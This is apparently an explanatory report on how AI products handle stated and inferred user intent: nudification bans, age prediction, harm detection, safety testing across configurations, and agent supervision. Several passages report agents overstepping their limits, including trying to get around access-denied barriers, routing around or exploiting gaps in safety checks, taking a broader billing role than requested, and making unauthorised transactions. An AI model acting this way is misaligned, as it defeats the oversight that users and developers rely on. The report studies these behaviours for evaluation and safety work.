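EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to ban AI systems that make such images, after what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) called global outrage over Grok. The ban began to apply on 2 December. It covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material.

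A company breaks the ban if it offers a system whose intended purpose is to make this material, or one that makes it as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without adequate safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists what can make the outcome foreseeable: the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or "user-facing functionalities". A preset such as "spicy" and a text box for photo-editing requests would presumably both count as user-facing functionalities. A company therefore can't escape the ban by removing a preset's label if the system still behaves the same way.

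The regulation does not ban adult modes as such. This part of it does not cover explicit pictures of invented people or drawings that don't realistically depict anyone. But if a company intends its system to make intimate images of real people, its safeguards should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted, and a user's click on a menu would not satisfy this.

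Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, national authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court. On the first day the ban applied, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. Its draft guidelines on applying the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

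The ban has had little visible effect so far. On 3 December, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too little time to judge the law. But these sites exist to make such images, so an assistant that infers harmful purposes well does not stop people from using them instead.

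### Stated age and predicted age

Age is a simpler test of the two designs because it has a correct answer, which a company can sometimes check. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT with stronger protections for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, users go into this version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18.

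OpenAI believes a user who claims to be 15, since few adults would lie to get a more restricted assistant, but it may not believe a user who claims to be 25. IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026) reports that, according to a support page OpenAI updated in October, the system can classify an account as a teenager's even if its owner gave an adult's date of birth. This approach is sensible and would work for other settings too, because a company can safely accept anyone's request for stricter rules and needs evidence only when someone asks for looser ones.

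ChatGPT's age prediction draws on the topics a user often discusses, how they use ChatGPT, how often and at what times of day, and the age of the account. None of these establishes the user's age. An adult who asks about school mathematics every afternoon may be a teacher or a parent. The prediction is probably weakest when a teenager first signs up, because a new account has little history.

Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers can appeal by submitting a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. If Persona confirms that they are over 18, OpenAI removes the teenage protections. The process doesn't correct the opposite error, because teenagers whom the system takes for adults have little reason to report it.

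Mistaking a teenager for an adult matters more as the adult version becomes more permissive. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, once OpenAI had better age controls, but OpenAI missed that date. Verification is important here because a company that unlocked erotica using age prediction alone could give access to teenagers whose habits resemble those of adults. Age prediction may still be good enough to decide who gets extra protection by default.

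Correctly predicting that a user is a teenager protects them only if the teenage version works. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by an institute at Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online. On accounts linked to a parent, testers posing as teenagers discussed self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour, and ChatGPT did not alert the parent. The system already had the right age but failed to detect what was happening in the conversation. Some of the other protections worked.

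An age check can also fail because a company doesn't apply it everywhere. Ofcom found that, under specific conditions, X users who had not proved they were adults could still access some pornography. X fixed this after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom noted that the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

### Guessing who means harm

Inferring a harmful purpose is much harder than inferring age, partly because harmful purposes are rare. Consider a hypothetical case in which one request in 1,000 is harmful. A company builds a detector that seems accurate, catching 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flagging only 1% of harmless ones.

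Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless requests, or 999. So about 9% of the 1,094 flagged requests are harmful. If the assistant refuses every flagged request, it turns away more than ten harmless requests for each harmful one it stops, and five harmful ones still get through.

| Per 100,000 requests, with 95% detection | Harmful and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Share of flagged requests that are harmful |
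|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 harmful, 1% false alarms | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 harmful, 0.1% false alarms | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 100 harmful, 1% false alarms | 950 | 990 | 49% |

A company would have to cut false alarms to a tenth of their current level before half of the flagged requests were harmful. The same detector would reach that level without any improvement if harmful requests were ten times as common, as they might be on a service for security testing. Minors are easier to flag reliably than harmful requests because they are more common. If a tenth of users were under 18, and a system caught 90% of them and misclassified 5% of adults, two-thirds of the accounts it flagged would belong to minors, even though the system is less accurate than the detector in the example.

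A second check on the flagged requests would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. With the same accuracy, it would flag about 90 harmful requests and only ten harmless ones, so 90% of the requests flagged twice would be harmful. But a second program that reads the same words will tend to make the same mistakes, such as flagging a novelist's question about poison. To do much better, the company needs a different kind of evidence, such as who the user is or what else they have asked.

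The 95% detection rate is also less reassuring because people who mean harm can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the detector, someone who tried 14 times would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent. A company can notice an account that keeps triggering the detector, but people also learn from each refusal. They can change the wording, add an innocent-sounding reason or split a task into several requests that each look harmless.

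When nine out of ten flags are wrong, the company shouldn't do anything as drastic as closing an account after a single flag, because that would mostly punish honest people. A milder response, such as a less detailed answer or a weaker model, does less harm when the detector is wrong.

### Judging the answer instead of the motive

OpenAI took this milder approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the model's system card, OpenAI had previously trained models either to help as fully as possible or to refuse, depending on whether the request seemed harmful. It replaced this with "safe completions", a form of training that focuses on whether the answer is safe. The model tries to be as helpful as it can within OpenAI's safety policy, whatever the user's motive appears to be.

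If a user asks how Hale prepared the poison, a model trained on safe completions doesn't have to work out whether the user is a historian, a novelist or a poisoner. It could explain what kind of poison it was, how the ship's surgeon recognised the symptoms and why the court believed him, but leave out how the poison was prepared. This would satisfy most historians and novelists but be of little use to a poisoner.

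The approach also protects against harmful requests that a detector misses, such as the five in the example above that got through because they looked innocent. If the model leaves out the dangerous details for everyone, those five users don't get them either. OpenAI reported that in its tests the new training made models more helpful overall and safer, particularly on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. When the models failed, their mistakes were less serious.

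Safe completions work only when the danger is in the details, though, and when honest users can do without those details. A security engineer who needs to show that a flaw is real can't do much with a general description of it. Safe completions also don't help with requests to undress someone in a photograph, because the harm comes from the person's lack of consent, and a less detailed image would still be a violation. And someone can ask for several safe answers and combine them into something harmful, so a company still has to look at more than one reply at a time.

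Anthropic offers another mild response for security requests. Claude Opus 5 comes with classifiers, programs that sort requests into categories, which can cause it to refuse a request as a cybersecurity risk. Programmers can have these refused requests rerun automatically on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The feature is in beta and works only if the programmer turns it on. By default, Anthropic then chooses the replacement model based on the category of refusal.

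This resembles ChatGPT moving distressed users to another model, except that here the programmer has agreed to the switch. The 999 honest requests flagged by mistake in the example now get an answer from an older model instead of no answer. But the 95 harmful requests also go to the older model, so this makes sense only if that model can do much less damage or will refuse the worst requests itself. Anthropic doesn't explain its reasoning in its instructions to programmers, but Opus 5 is considerably more capable than its predecessor, so it seems reasonable to put stricter controls on it.

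When Opus 5 declines a request, Anthropic tells the programmer's software the category of the refusal. An honest programmer can use this to work out what went wrong and rephrase the request or apply for wider access. The category also gives a dishonest programmer some information, though a broad one such as cybersecurity reveals little.

### Verified access

Security work is the clearest case where neither a user-selected mode nor a guess about intent is enough. Defenders of computer systems look for the same weaknesses as attackers and may send an assistant the same request. They differ in who they are and whether the system's owner has given them permission, which the assistant can't tell from the request.

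AI companies have therefore begun to ask for evidence. In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which people who verify their identity face fewer restrictions on security work. Anthropic announced a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals when it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April. Both are modes in a sense, but users can't turn them on just by selecting them.

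The expert mode from the start of this section shows how much verification might achieve. It attracted 50 harmful users and 4,995 harmless ones. Suppose an identity check deters or rejects 90% of the harmful users and 10% of the harmless ones, some of whom lack the right documents or don't want to share them. That leaves five harmful users and about 4,500 harmless ones, so roughly 0.1% of the remaining users are harmful.

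This is a large improvement, but 0.1% is also the share among all the assistant's users. In this example, the check has only cancelled out the mode's tendency to attract people who would misuse it, and about 500 honest users have lost access. Giving verified users more freedom then needs another justification, such as their greater need for detailed answers or the fact that the company knows their names. Someone who has shown a passport is easier to trace and has more to lose, which may deter people the check would not catch.

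Verification also establishes who opened an account, but not what they will do with it. A real security engineer may test a system without permission, and someone may steal an engineer's password. Companies still have to watch how people use verified accounts, though they can watch a few thousand accounts more closely than they can watch everyone.

Small firms, students and independent researchers do a good deal of useful security work, but they may find it hardest to prove that they are professionals. A company could reduce this problem by asking instead for evidence about the task, such as proof that the user controls the system they want to test. Such evidence would also distinguish defenders from attackers better than proof of profession would.

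### Who is responsible?

A company that offers a permissive mode has trouble arguing later that it didn't expect people to use it, because the company named the mode, decided what it would allow and approved it for release. Bonta's office made this argument against xAI when it pointed out that the company had used "spicy mode" in its marketing.

The name alone is not conclusive, because xAI could argue that it meant the setting for pictures of invented people, which is lawful in many places. The timing is harder to explain. The Verge published its test in August 2025, and consumer groups asked for an investigation within days. By the time people on X were undressing people in photographs in December, xAI had known for months that its image tools could sexualise real people, which would count as notice whatever the setting was called.

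Inferred intent leaves less of a record than a mode does. If an assistant decides from the conversation that a user is an adult writing fiction and relaxes its rules, the user may never have asked it to, and there may be no record of why it did. The user's own words survive, and these can be better evidence than a click. AI Forensics could study what happened on X because people had made their requests in public posts. But those words may not show what the user claimed to be entitled to or what the company's system accepted, both of which a mode records with a date.

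If a labelled mode makes a company easier to sue, its lawyers may prefer an assistant that becomes more permissive without any label. Users and regulators would then find it harder to see what the company allows. The European ban reduces the incentive to avoid labels because it applies to whatever a system foreseeably does.

A vague label can also make it harder to hold users responsible. Someone who types a request to undress a colleague's photograph has made their purpose plain, but someone who picks "spicy" for a video of a singer at a festival may not have known what they would get. The EU's rule for users of such systems applies only when they act for the purpose of making the banned material. A person who did want the nude video could therefore claim to have expected something milder, and the setting's name would make that claim easier to believe.

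## How much testing and supervision does each design need?

The European ban on nudification covers outcomes that a company could reasonably have foreseen, so companies have good reason to test their systems before release. Outside evaluators have to check the results with less access to the product than the companies have. Users also have to supervise assistants, particularly agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files or sending emails.

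### How settings multiply

Suppose an assistant has four models, five effort levels, eight personalities and a memory that users can turn on or off. It then has 320 possible configurations (4 × 5 × 8 × 2). These numbers are realistic, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has five effort levels and ChatGPT has seven personalities, even before users adjust its warmth or emoji. If its developer tested each configuration on 500 factual questions, it would have 160,000 answers to mark. Replacing one of the four models would add another 40,000.

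The company can save a lot of work by testing only some of the configurations. Starting from the default and changing one setting at a time requires 16 configurations. This method would miss faults that two settings cause together, for example if a friendly personality were accurate at high effort but agreed with almost anything at low effort. A well-chosen set of 40 configurations can include every pair of settings, though not every combination of three.

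An average across all users is a poor substitute for testing each personality separately. Suppose one personality writes 2.5% of the assistant's replies, and an update doubles its error rate from 5% to 10%. The error rate for the whole assistant rises only from 5% to 5.125%, which the company would probably attribute to chance. The company also has to choose the right test questions, since standard tests missed most of the harm when Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer.

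If the company replaces the model and effort menus with a router, users have fewer decisions to make, but the company has just as many behaviours to test, because the router can still select any of the 20 combinations of model and effort. The company also has to test the router, and it can't do this by testing each model separately. If the fast model fails on 40 of 1,000 requests and the slow model fails on 20 different ones, the router could produce anywhere from 0 to 60 failures, depending on which model it picks for each request.

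A router can also cause faults that neither model has alone. In *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025), Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist whose lab has studied routing, believed, but could not confirm, that GPT-5's router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, and that this caused subtle contradictions in the answer. Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, said an advantage of routed systems is that a company can upgrade one part at a time. But each upgrade may change which model is best for a given request, so the company would need to test the router again.

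### How the goblins spread

A change to one personality can affect people who didn't select it, so configurations are less separate than counting them suggests. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such case.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The model mostly used the words in metaphors, and OpenAI wasn't particularly alarmed.

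Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. This time OpenAI noticed that they were concentrated among users who had selected the Nerdy personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response in Nerdy as elsewhere.

Nerdy's system prompt, which called for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness, explained some of this. But the habit had grown from one model to the next, and OpenAI suspected that training was strengthening it. Its staff used Codex to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. They found that the cause was a reward, a score that the model learns to increase. OpenAI had designed this reward to encourage the Nerdy style, and in 76.2% of the datasets they checked,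 it tended to give higher scores to the outputs with creatures.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt during training. This is probably because the personalities share one model, so training that makes "goblin" more likely under one prompt can also make it more likely under the others.

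Reusing the model's outputs as training data then spread the habit further. Companies often train models on examples of good replies, some of which come from earlier models. Once a few of these examples mentioned goblins, training on them made the model mention goblins more often, and some of those new replies could end up in the next set of examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the training examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

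OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. This came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4 had, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it as beginning "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", with an exception for when they are clearly relevant.

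Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a reward for a friendly personality could favour flattery in the same way, and flattery is much harder to count than a rare noun. It would also affect people who never opened the personality menu, and removing the personality later wouldn't necessarily stop it. A company that trains a model for one personality therefore has to retest the others, including the default. Creating the personality with a system prompt alone avoids this problem, because a prompt doesn't change the model. That seems a good reason to prefer prompts where they work well enough.

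### What outside evaluators can check

Companies publish most of their test results in system cards, reports that accompany new models. The cards usually distinguish between models, but are much less consistent about other settings.

OpenAI gave separate safety results for Instant and Thinking in its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2. Paying users could also let ChatGPT switch between the two, and separate results can't show how well that switching worked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers the Thinking version but not GPT-5.4 Pro.

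OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's improvement in factual accuracy was especially large at very low reasoning effort, but it describes many of the results on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers and users intend, at maximum effort. In one test at maximum effort, agents met a barrier such as an access-denied error. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it 64% of the time, and Astra did so 19% of the time. These rates may not apply at lower effort levels. OpenAI also ran its deception tests without the standard instructions that its own products give the model, so the products may be less deceptive than those results suggest.

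The card's comparisons on health, factual errors and workplace behaviour are between models, not personalities. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page likewise lists recent cards by model and product. If OpenAI has compared Friendly with Candid on accuracy, outsiders can't learn the result from the card's comparisons.

A model's effort level can greatly change its test score. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June card shows Claude Fable 5 scoring roughly 11.5% on a hard coding test at low effort and 30.9% at max, while GPT-5.5 stayed near 5% to 6% at every level. A score for Fable 5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the effort level.

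Even the companies can get the configuration wrong. Anthropic first reported that Fable 5 did best at max effort on Vending-Bench, one of its tests of professional work, and corrected this to high effort two days later. OpenAI revised Astra's health scores because it had run the tests with the wrong configuration. These mistakes are much like users' mode errors, except that they affect everyone who relies on the published results.

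Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for the public, while Mythos 5 is only for vetted partners and lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic tested whichever configuration suited the question and labelled the results to show which it had used. On alignment, it reported a low level of misbehaviour for Mythos 5 and argued that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model was the same.

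That is a reasonable inference when the safeguards don't intervene, but a shared model doesn't guarantee similar behaviour under different instructions. Nerdy and the default personality, for example, shared a model. In another example, from Anthropic's card, the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had, and Anthropic largely fixed this by changing the system prompt in its own Claude app. Apps that other companies build on the same model don't automatically get that prompt.

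Test results also go out of date. In October 2025 OpenAI compared the 15 August and 3 October versions of GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. It said its work with mental health experts had cut the share of unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. Test results for the August version would have been largely obsolete by October, although the name in the menu was the same.

Evaluators also need to know which model answered in order to interpret any result. When Fable 5's safeguards intervene in Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers instead and the app notifies the user. For programmers who opt in to a replacement model, the response records the change. Some other interfaces switch automatically and record the switch as an event in the session. These notices and records are better than ChatGPT's October 2025 policy of naming the active model when a user asked, because they let researchers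 separate the two models' answers afterwards.

Anthropic originally planned to limit Claude's effectiveness on requests to help develop frontier AI models. The first version of the document, quoted in the Hacker News discussion *System Card*, said these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". An outside researcher could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best effort. Two days later, Anthropic replaced this plan with a switch to an Opus model, as with its other new safeguards.

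The main AI laws don't appear to require tests of every configuration. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with simulated attacks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly address catastrophic risks from such models. A company could probably comply with all three without comparing the accuracy of its assistant's different personalities.

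### Asking permission for each step

Users of agents have to decide how closely to supervise them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask permission before it runs a command, and users can see exactly what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

This figure doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are probably safe. An experiment by Anthropic is more revealing. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. (Nothing dangerous would have run if they approved.)

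Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own files. Even so, a user who approves a long series of harmless commands is likely to approve a harmful one out of habit.

Many users avoid approval requests. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Almost half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and most of these rules are broad enough to allow practically anything. The Decoder reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. A company that offers step-by-step approval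 therefore can't assume its users are supervising each step.

### Showing a plan first

An agent can instead show its user a plan before it starts. Anthropic says that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests to run a command. They evidently pay more attention to plans, but they may be rejecting them because they want a different feature or approach, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step. A short plan may also leave out the command that does the damage.

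*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested a Plan Mode for an agent that works in Excel. All 24 participants did one task in Plan Mode and a similar one in Act Mode, where the agent started work immediately. Half made a budget and a schedule, while the others used data to choose a holiday and a film.

In Plan Mode, the agent read the spreadsheet, asked about anything unclear, and wrote a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps. The user could edit the plan, ask for changes or run only the first few steps. The agent couldn't edit the spreadsheet until the user clicked a button to execute the plan.

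Kumar and colleagues first gave a single agent the instructions for both modes, but it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet when it was supposed to be planning. They solved this by building a separate planning agent with no editing tools. When a mode is meant to prevent an action, removing the tools is safer than giving an instruction, because the agent can't take the action even if it misunderstands the mode. This restriction is also simpler to test.

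Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and the questions affected when participants explained what they wanted. In Plan Mode, they gave 44% of their requirements in reply to a question and 14% after seeing the agent's edits, compared with over 41% after seeing the edits in Act Mode.

| Average per task | Plan Mode | Act Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation turns | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Turns spent refining the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
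| Minutes | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| Approximate tokens the model generated | 11,000 | 17,000 |

Planning avoided some later correction, but the whole task took about a minute and a half longer. The finished spreadsheets had similar features, and 22 of 24 participants were satisfied with the one they made in Plan Mode, compared with 23 for Act Mode. Most preferred working in Plan Mode, but nine people who tended to start with detailed requests enjoyed Act Mode more.

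Few participants closely supervised the plan. Only ten changed the first version, and two of them edited it directly in the interface, although 14 said they liked being able to. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a control can be valuable even when people don't use it, because it makes them feel in charge. That may be true for a household budget, but feeling in charge doesn't protect people from a bad plan, and it might make them less likely to check it.

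The tasks were short, almost all participants were new to spreadsheet agents, and a mistake would have had little effect on them. The study is therefore better evidence that plans help people explain what they want than that plans help them catch harmful actions. Kumar and colleagues work at Microsoft, which has since added Plan Mode to Excel.

### Letting the agent decide when to ask

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. A classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking permission for each step.

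The check relies partly on inferred intent. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account. The check stopped this because the role went far beyond the request.

Anthropic gave the classifier the same dangerous commands it had shown the testers.

| Dangerous commands | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
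|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The automatic check stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. Requiring the tester's approval as well would have stopped only six more, leaving 110 that would have got through. For this kind of obvious danger, asking people to approve every command adds very little to the automatic check.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption, and doesn't report how often the check blocks safe commands. It still advises people to review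 high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to pause for the user's approval, such as before making a purchase or sending certain messages. It tested models with and without the policy in simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The table shows how often the agents caused an unintended outcome.

| Model and outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
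|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all unintended outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all unintended outcomes | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy helped Sol a lot but made little difference to Astra, which was already much more careful. A better model may therefore need fewer rules about when to ask. But the policy protects users only if they read the question before answering it. They might be more likely to do so if they were asked less often, although Anthropic's testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

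Automatic checks reduce the user's work, but the developer has to test them. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack its classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were deliberately difficult, so the classifier probably misses a smaller share of dangerous actions in normal use.

The developer also has to test what the agent does when a check refuses an action. OpenAI tested this with Auto-review, a similar check in Codex. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refusal in 5% of attempts, usually by repeating nearly the same command. In 0.3% of attempts, it exploited gaps in a badly configured version of the check. Astra neither tried to get around refusals nor exploited the gaps.

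## How can a product combine stated and inferred intent?

An agent that works on its own but asks for approval before making a purchase relies on both inferred and stated intent. Chat assistants can combine the two in at least four ways: choose a mode automatically but let users override it, ask a question before answering, show users what they have inferred so that users can correct it, or offer a setting that lasts for only one message. In each case, someone has to decide when the system should act on its guess and when it should let the user decide.

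### When is a question worth asking?

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out a rule for this in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the software can take the next step. His example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment without asking.

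Horvitz assigned a value to each possible outcome, such as opening the calendar for someone who didn't want it, and weighted the values by their probabilities. LookOut then picked the option with the highest expected value. This produced two thresholds for the probability that the user wanted the action. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, acted above the upper one, and asked in between.

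The rule is simpler for an assistant that must either answer or ask. Suppose its guess is right with probability p, an error costs L and a question costs c. Answering immediately has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. If the user's reply would settle the matter, asking costs only c. The assistant should therefore ask when:

(1 − p)L > c

Suppose one user asks for a poem, and the assistant is 90% sure they want it to rhyme. Another asks how much of a painkiller to give, and the assistant is 90% sure the patient is an adult. If the nuisance of being asked one question counts as 1, the wrong kind of poem might count as 5, because the user has to read it and ask again, while a wrong dose might count as 10,000.

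If the assistant has a 10% chance of guessing wrong, the expected loss from guessing is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the poem and 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 for the dose. Asking has a loss of 1, so the assistant should write the poem without asking but ask about the dose. It should skip the question only if it is more than 80% sure about the poem, or more than 99.99% sure about the dose.

A product that asks a question whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level will ask too often about low-stakes requests, such as poems, or too rarely about high-stakes ones, such as medication doses. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed confidence levels with a method that weighs the benefit of each question against a penalty for asking it. One test mixed guessing an animal with diagnosing a disease, and the diagnosis earned ten times as many points. Across four kinds of task and several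 penalty sizes, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

The simple rule assumes that the reply removes all doubt. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a paper on robots, gives a more general condition, which is that a question is worth asking only if the answer reduces the expected loss from the decision by more than the burden of asking. For example, asking for the patient's weight doesn't help if the person giving the painkiller doesn't know it.

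Sometimes the assistant can help without determining exactly what the user wants. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar for the whole week. An assistant could similarly give separate, clearly labelled doses for adults and children.

A product can also answer first and let the user correct it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, found that when corrections take little effort, asking first often has no advantage. But their simulated users had been told what they wanted and responded accordingly. Real users can't correct errors they don't notice, and while they would notice that a poem didn't rhyme, they might not notice that a dose given for a child was an adult's.

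They also found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort increased. A user who selects a high effort level because the request is important might therefore get fewer questions. On household planning tasks, their method satisfied 56% to 59% of the simulated users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.

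All of this depends on the assistant's estimate of p. If the assistant is right 90% of the time but is almost certain of its guesses, it will skip the question about the dose.

### An automatic default with an override

ChatGPT's Auto setting selected how much reasoning to use, but paying users could choose for themselves. LookOut offered a more flexible override because users could set the two confidence thresholds that determined when it interrupted or acted.

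*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) tested a similar control in SpotMe, an assistant that monitors the user's screen, speech and clicks. Users set a limit on how much it can intervene. Under Silence it never interrupts, under Ask it can offer help, and under Assist it can help without asking. The system still decides what to do within that limit, so Assist doesn't mean constant help.

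Sixteen people used SpotMe to explore a public dashboard about deaths involving the police, then said which setting they would want on their own computers. Seven chose Assist, four chose Ask, two chose Silence, and three said it depended on the context. One of the people who chose Assist thought answering repeated offers of help would become "tedious and annoying". Another would have switched to Ask if SpotMe had started interrupting repeatedly. People who preferred Ask mostly wanted to finish their own thinking first.

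Everyone made this choice after a single session of about 90 minutes that began with SpotMe set to Assist, which may have made that setting more popular. One participant who chose Silence still wanted SpotMe to step in if they were completely misreading the data, which a fixed limit can't allow for. A product can handle this exception with a rule based on how serious an error would be.

Many people leave an override unused even when they know about it. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), Su, Rimell and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, gave people an assistant with two modes. "Teach-me" guided them through writing an essay, and "Tell-me" could write the text. One group began in Teach-me and unlocked Tell-me once software judged that their draft contained a position and a supporting argument. A banner told them when Tell-me was unlocked, but they had to switch modes themselves.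 Of the 98 people who unlocked Tell-me, 46 used it.

The starting mode clearly mattered, since 81% of the group's requests went to Teach-me. But the other 52 were not necessarily badly served, as some may have preferred guidance or had little left to write.

The full experiment had 398 participants, including 99 who wrote without AI. A second group had only Tell-me from the start. A third began in Teach-me and unlocked Tell-me on a timer, regardless of what they had written. Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages without help. Half of the passages contained an error.

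| | Tell-me from the start | Unlocked by progress | Unlocked by timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent writing | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Share of essay copied from the assistant | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Detected errors classified correctly | 78% | 90% | 84% |

People who unlocked Tell-me through their own progress put more effort into writing and judged the passages faster than those who had it from the start, so both groups took about 45 minutes in total. Those who unlocked it were better at identifying the kind of error they had found, but not significantly better at telling sound passages from flawed ones.

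It's hard to say how much of this came from the unlocking rule. The group with Tell-me from the start never had Teach-me, so the guidance itself could explain much of the difference. The timer group is a better comparison, but Su and colleagues recruited it later, and 34 of its 94 members submitted their essays without receiving the unlock. A software fault caused 14 of those cases.

### Asking before answering

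In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found little sign that clarifying questions annoy users, a common assumption, but they did find a more worrying problem. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock, with several fixed requirements. For half of the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before answering. Each person saw one good answer and two that broke a requirement, such as a lock that couldn't be installed within the week.

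| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Good answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Only 17% of the group that got the questions found them much extra effort, and the group as a whole was more satisfied with the assistant. But they also felt less need to double-check its answers. The questions raised acceptance of good and faulty answers by similar amounts, so people did not get better at telling them apart. Some of the increase probably came from answers that suited people better, because the assistant used their replies to the questions.

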